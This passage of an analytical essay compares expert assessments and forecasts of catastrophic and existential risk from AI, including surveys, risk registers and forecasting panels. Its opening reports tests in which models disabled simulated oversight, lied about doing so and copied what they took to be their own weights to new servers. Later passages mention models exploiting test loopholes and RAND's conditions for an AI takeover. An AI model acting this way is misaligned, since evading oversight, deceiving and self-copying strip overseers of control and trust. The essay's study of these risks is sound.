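Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet meet the first condition. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Researchers told one model that certain files were its own code and parameters, and it copied them to new servers. But agents still failed at long tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

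The judgement that AI systems lack the abilities needed for a lasting loss of control predates the Hugging Face attack and the other incidents of 2026, in which agents got around some controls but people contained the harm. The judgement may still be right, but evidence from 2025 can't establish that for the models of December 2026.

Bengio and colleagues report only that experts disagree about the likelihood of losing control of AI. Some think extinction is plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues don't count how many experts hold each view, so their account is not evidence that opinion is evenly divided.

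Bengio and colleagues treat competition between companies and between countries as a cause of risk. This supports premise 2, but they don't estimate how much risk the pressure adds, and they recommend no policy.

These assessments make no policy recommendations because governments asked for none. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio wrote that the May 2024 interim edition made no policy recommendations "as requested". Defenders of innovation-first policy therefore can't cite the lack of recommendations as a finding that rules are unnecessary. In its summary of the same edition, the UK government acknowledged that decisions by societies and governments would significantly affect the future of AI.

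The main judgement about loss of control has changed little between editions. The 75 experts who contributed to the *International Scientific Report* (2024) disagreed about it. The first full edition, in January 2025, found broad agreement that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, but widely differing views on the next several years. The 2026 edition adds evidence that models recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Extreme dangers take up a larger share of this edition, partly because it drops several subjects from the 2025 edition, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

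The writers also published an update in October 2025 because they thought AI was advancing too fast for one report a year. At the launch of the 2026 edition, Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that capabilities were still improving much faster than people's ability to manage the risks, and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

### The United Nations panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, published a preliminary report in July 2026. Like the International AI Safety Report, it reviews existing research. Bengio co-chairs the panel, so the agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation.

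The panel warns that the gap between AI capabilities and effective ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also says that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. But the lack of a guarantee is weak evidence of how likely harm is. Nobody can guarantee that a new medicine will never kill a patient, and doctors still need to know how often it does.

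The panel's executive summary gives no probability or time span for a catastrophe and does not mention extinction. It does say that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", which would be an existential catastrophe if permanent and worldwide. The panel published its findings less than two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, so they too omit the year's clearest evidence.

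Like Bengio and colleagues, the panel is allowed to inform policy but not to prescribe it. It still names the "rapid, unchecked deployment" of AI as a source of considerable risk, and so treats a lack of oversight as part of the cause. UN India's *AI explained* summarises the findings as a warning that the chance to establish effective global governance may not last long. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further and told governments at the launch "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). This was his own advice, as the panel had not compared the risks of waiting with those of acting.

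### National registers and a short time span

Britain's National Risk Register is a public list of emergencies that the government prepares for. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they find plausible after discarding highly unlikely ones. They then estimate how likely that scenario is within five years, or within two years for a deliberate attack.

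This method can leave extinction out even if officials think it possible. Suppose they believed AI had a 3% chance of causing human extinction between 2022 and 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.19% in any five years, which falls in the register's lowest category, for anything below 0.2%. They might reasonably discard the scenario as too unlikely, although a 3% chance of extinction this century would be an enormous danger.

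The harm scale has a similar limit, because its highest level for deaths starts at about a thousand. The 2023 edition describes a pandemic that could kill 840,000 people in Britain, which puts it in the same category as an event that killed everyone in the country. This makes little difference for planning hospitals and emergency services, but it means the register can't show how a global catastrophe compares with an existential one.

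The British government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that develops over many years. Its Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025 describes 26 such risks, including those from AI. The analysis is meant to help officials plan and doesn't estimate the chance of extinction. Loss of control is hard to classify as chronic or acute, since misaligned systems might spread slowly for years and then cause harm within days.

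US intelligence agencies give Congress an annual threat assessment that deals mainly with foreign governments, terrorists and criminals. In the March 2025 edition, they discussed AI chiefly as a field of competition with China, which they judged was aiming to become the most influential AI power by 2030. An American laboratory losing control of its own system would not be a foreign threat, so the agencies' focus on China doesn't mean they compared the two dangers and judged China the greater.

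### RAND and the World Economic Forum

Congress asked for a broader assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. RAND researchers did the work for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in October 2024. They examined AI, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, mainly over the next decade. They expected the risk from AI to grow, partly because AI could make other catastrophes such as pandemics and nuclear war more likely, but they were very uncertain how large the risk is. Scientists can use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often large asteroids strike, but they have no similar record for AI.

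In a 2025 RAND study, researchers analyzed scenarios in which AI causes human extinction and looked for reasons each would fail. They found extinction immensely difficult to cause but could not rule it out. They concluded that an AI system would need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people, and survive without human maintenance. Safeguards could interfere with several of these, for instance by keeping AI systems out of weapons and laboratories that handle pathogens. The researchers did not estimate how likely extinction is or when it might happen, and they did not compare government policies. Their failure to rule out extinction is weak evidence that it is likely, because even very improbable events are usually hard to prove impossible.

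For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts to rate the severity of 33 risks. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten, so the respondents evidently expect the harm to grow. However, this category covers any serious damage to people, businesses or ecosystems, so someone worried about unemployment could rate it as highly as someone worried about extinction.

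### What AI researchers say when asked

The research group AI Impacts runs the longest-running survey of AI researchers, which it conducted in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The organisers randomly assigned them to several versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This phrase is close to the definition of an existential catastrophe, but the answers don't separate the risk of extinction from the risk of disempowerment.

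| Cause named in the question | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* mistakenly reported the 5% median as a mean. It also quotes the finding that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance above 10%.

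The last row of the table should not have a higher median than the first. Failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The two groups contained different people, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between random samples of this size. The wording probably brought a particular disaster to mind and made it seem more likely. The estimate is imprecise, since a slight change in the question doubled it.

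Only about 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey answered. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the results exaggerate the concern in the field. If the other 85% would have given an average of 4%, the mean for everyone would be 5.8% instead of 16.2%. The results could also understate the concern, for example if researchers at leading laboratories were more worried than average but too busy to reply. The organisers tried to limit the problem by revealing little about the survey's content in advance.

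Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the questions and argued that speculation about the distant future distracts from discrimination and other present harms. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replied in October 2025 that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the survey's methods. The choice of questions can affect the answers, as the table shows, but researchers asked about extinction could have answered zero instead of giving it a 5% chance.

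A self-selected audience can answer very differently from researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began. AI had also advanced since 2023, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question in a parenthesis, which may have raised the answers.

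For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier laboratories. Laboratory staff may know more about unreleased systems, but they may overrate the technology they work on. The researchers disagreed about which forms of governance would help, and the study gives no probabilities.

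### Experts and superforecasters

AI researchers know how the technology works, but may have little practice in forecasting. Superforecasters have the opposite strength, because they have predicted world events unusually accurately but often know less about AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought 169 experts and superforecasters together in 2022. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and then revised their estimates. The medians for 2100 were:

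| Event caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 3% | 0.38% |

People often cite the experts' 3% alone, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* does, although the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that. There are reasons to doubt both figures. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events months or a few years away, not unprecedented ones decades away. The organisers recruited some of the experts through groups that work on existential risk, and people who choose such work are likely to be more worried than others.

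A smaller study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, examined why the two sides disagree. Its 22 participants already held strongly different views on the danger. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Long discussions barely changed either side's views, so ignorance of the other side's arguments was not the main cause of the disagreement.

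The gap shrank when participants considered a longer period and a wider range of very bad outcomes. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was about 30% and the concerned group's about 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon powerful AI will arrive and how quickly it will change the world. Someone who expects the danger to come centuries from now can consistently favour innovation today, because future governments would have plenty of time to act.

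### The LEAP forecasts of 2026

Newer forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people died within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

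| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five in the last two columns and by more than twelve in the first. Forecasters explained that faster progress leaves society and governments less time to adapt, which supports premise 4. The survey didn't ask about extinction. A catastrophe that killed 10% of people would leave more than seven billion alive, so most of this risk may come from disasters that humanity could recover from.

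The panel considers smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so the superforecasters were not more optimistic than the experts about every AI risk. Members of the public gave 35%.

The median forecasts hide wide disagreement among experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A government that relied only on the median would miss how many experts think the danger is much greater or much smaller.

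### The panels' record on AI progress

The forecasters' predictions about AI capabilities can already be checked, unlike their forecasts of extinction by 2100. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests.

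According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers also moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. The median date by which respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task moved forward 13 years, to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, full automation should not take another 69 years, so the answers again depended heavily on how the question was framed.

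The panels underestimated AI progress, which is some reason to think they also underestimate the danger. The LEAP experts put the risk for 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. But safeguards may also improve faster than expected. The people who predicted AI progress best in the tournament did not give clearly higher or lower estimates of existential risk than the others, so their accuracy is little help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

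Even if forecasts underestimate the pace of AI progress, that doesn't prove the most dramatic forecasts are right. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Those leaders know about models that outsiders haven't seen, but impressive predictions can also help them attract investors.

### Forecasts that depend on policy

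A forecast of total risk includes a guess about what governments will do. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 8% under an innovation-first policy and 2% under a safety-first one, and thinks the two policies equally likely. Another puts it at 5% whatever governments do. Both would answer 5% in a survey, although only the first thinks the choice of policy affects the risk.

Sarma and colleagues make the same point about forecasts in general and recommend asking forecasters how their answers would differ under different policies. None of the surveys described above had respondents estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe separately under an innovation-first policy and a safety-first one.

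*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over a five-year period. The survey had three rounds, and the experts saw one another's reasons between rounds. They considered two scenarios, "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and one with "pragmatic mitigations". A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

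Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance above 10% of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. Their estimate for competitive dynamics, which covers companies or states releasing unsafe AI because they are racing, fell from 16.6% to between 5% and 10%. Their estimate for dangerous capabilities started at 21.5% and stayed above 10%.

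These results support the claim that stronger safeguards would help, but they don't give a value for *a*, the existential risk that the forgone rules would have removed. They count catastrophes that aren't existential, such as a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. The figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can raise a lot. Some mitigations could happen without the rules, because companies could adopt them voluntarily or an innovation-first government could pay for them. The percentages can't be added up, because a biological attack that used AI might fall under more than one of the 24 risks.

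One person's forecast depends explicitly on policy. According to the news report *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His estimate for a world that does regulate AI isn't given, so it is unclear how much he thinks rules would help. Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50%, according to the same report, with no stated deadline or policy.

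The LEAP survey compares speeds of progress, which policy can influence. Suppose a rule lowered the chance of rapid progress from 40% to 35% and raised the chance of slow progress by the same amount. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress, so the rule would lower the overall chance by 0.4 percentage points. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' estimate for extinction was a quarter of their estimate for a catastrophe. If that ratio holds, the rule would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points, twice the reduction calculated earlier for a year's delay.

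This is a rough illustration, because the five-point change is invented and the calculation combines medians from different panels. LEAP also did not directly ask how likely rapid progress is. In an earlier survey, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. That figure is a prediction of other people's answers, not a 23% probability of rapid progress, and *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute changed its wording after critics pointed this out. The calculation also leaves out rules that make AI safer without slowing it down, such as a duty to monitor agents.

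Some LEAP forecasters assumed that smaller disasters would lead governments to adopt protective rules before one killed 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American export controls of June 2026 did not count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models. If governments are less willing to act than those forecasters assumed, the forecasters' own reasoning implies that their estimates of the danger are too low.

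### Comparison of the assessments

| Assessment | Method | Time span | Is extinction in scope? | Result for AI | Is policy treated as a cause of risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Review of research | To 2030 for capabilities, open for risks | Yes | No probability; experts disagree | Partly, through competition |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026 | Review of research | None given | Not mentioned in the executive summary | No probability; catastrophe possible | Partly, through unchecked deployment |
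| UK National Risk Register | Officials rate reasonable worst cases | Two or five years | No | No estimate of extinction | No |
| US threat assessment, 2025 | Judgement of intelligence agencies | Mainly the near term | No | Focus on competition with China | No |
| RAND on global catastrophes, 2024 | Review of research | About ten years | Yes | Risk growing, size very uncertain | No comparison of policies |
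| RAND on extinction, 2025 | Scenario analysis | None given | Yes | Very hard to cause, but not ruled out | No comparison of policies |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Survey of over 1,300 experts | Two and ten years | Not separately | 30th and fifth in severity | No |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Survey of 2,778 AI researchers | Open, or 100 years | Yes, together with disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording | No |
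| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Forecasts and debate among 169 people | To 2100 | Yes | 3% for AI experts, 0.38% for superforecasters | No |
| *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* | Forecasts and debate among 22 people | To 2100 | Yes | 20% for the concerned, 0.12% for sceptics | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP, 2026 | Repeated expert panel | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 | No, over 10% of people die | 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Only the speed of progress varies |
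| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 survey | Three rounds with 272 experts | Five years | No, a million deaths or $100 billion lost | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities under business as usual | Partly, by comparing scenarios with and without mitigations |
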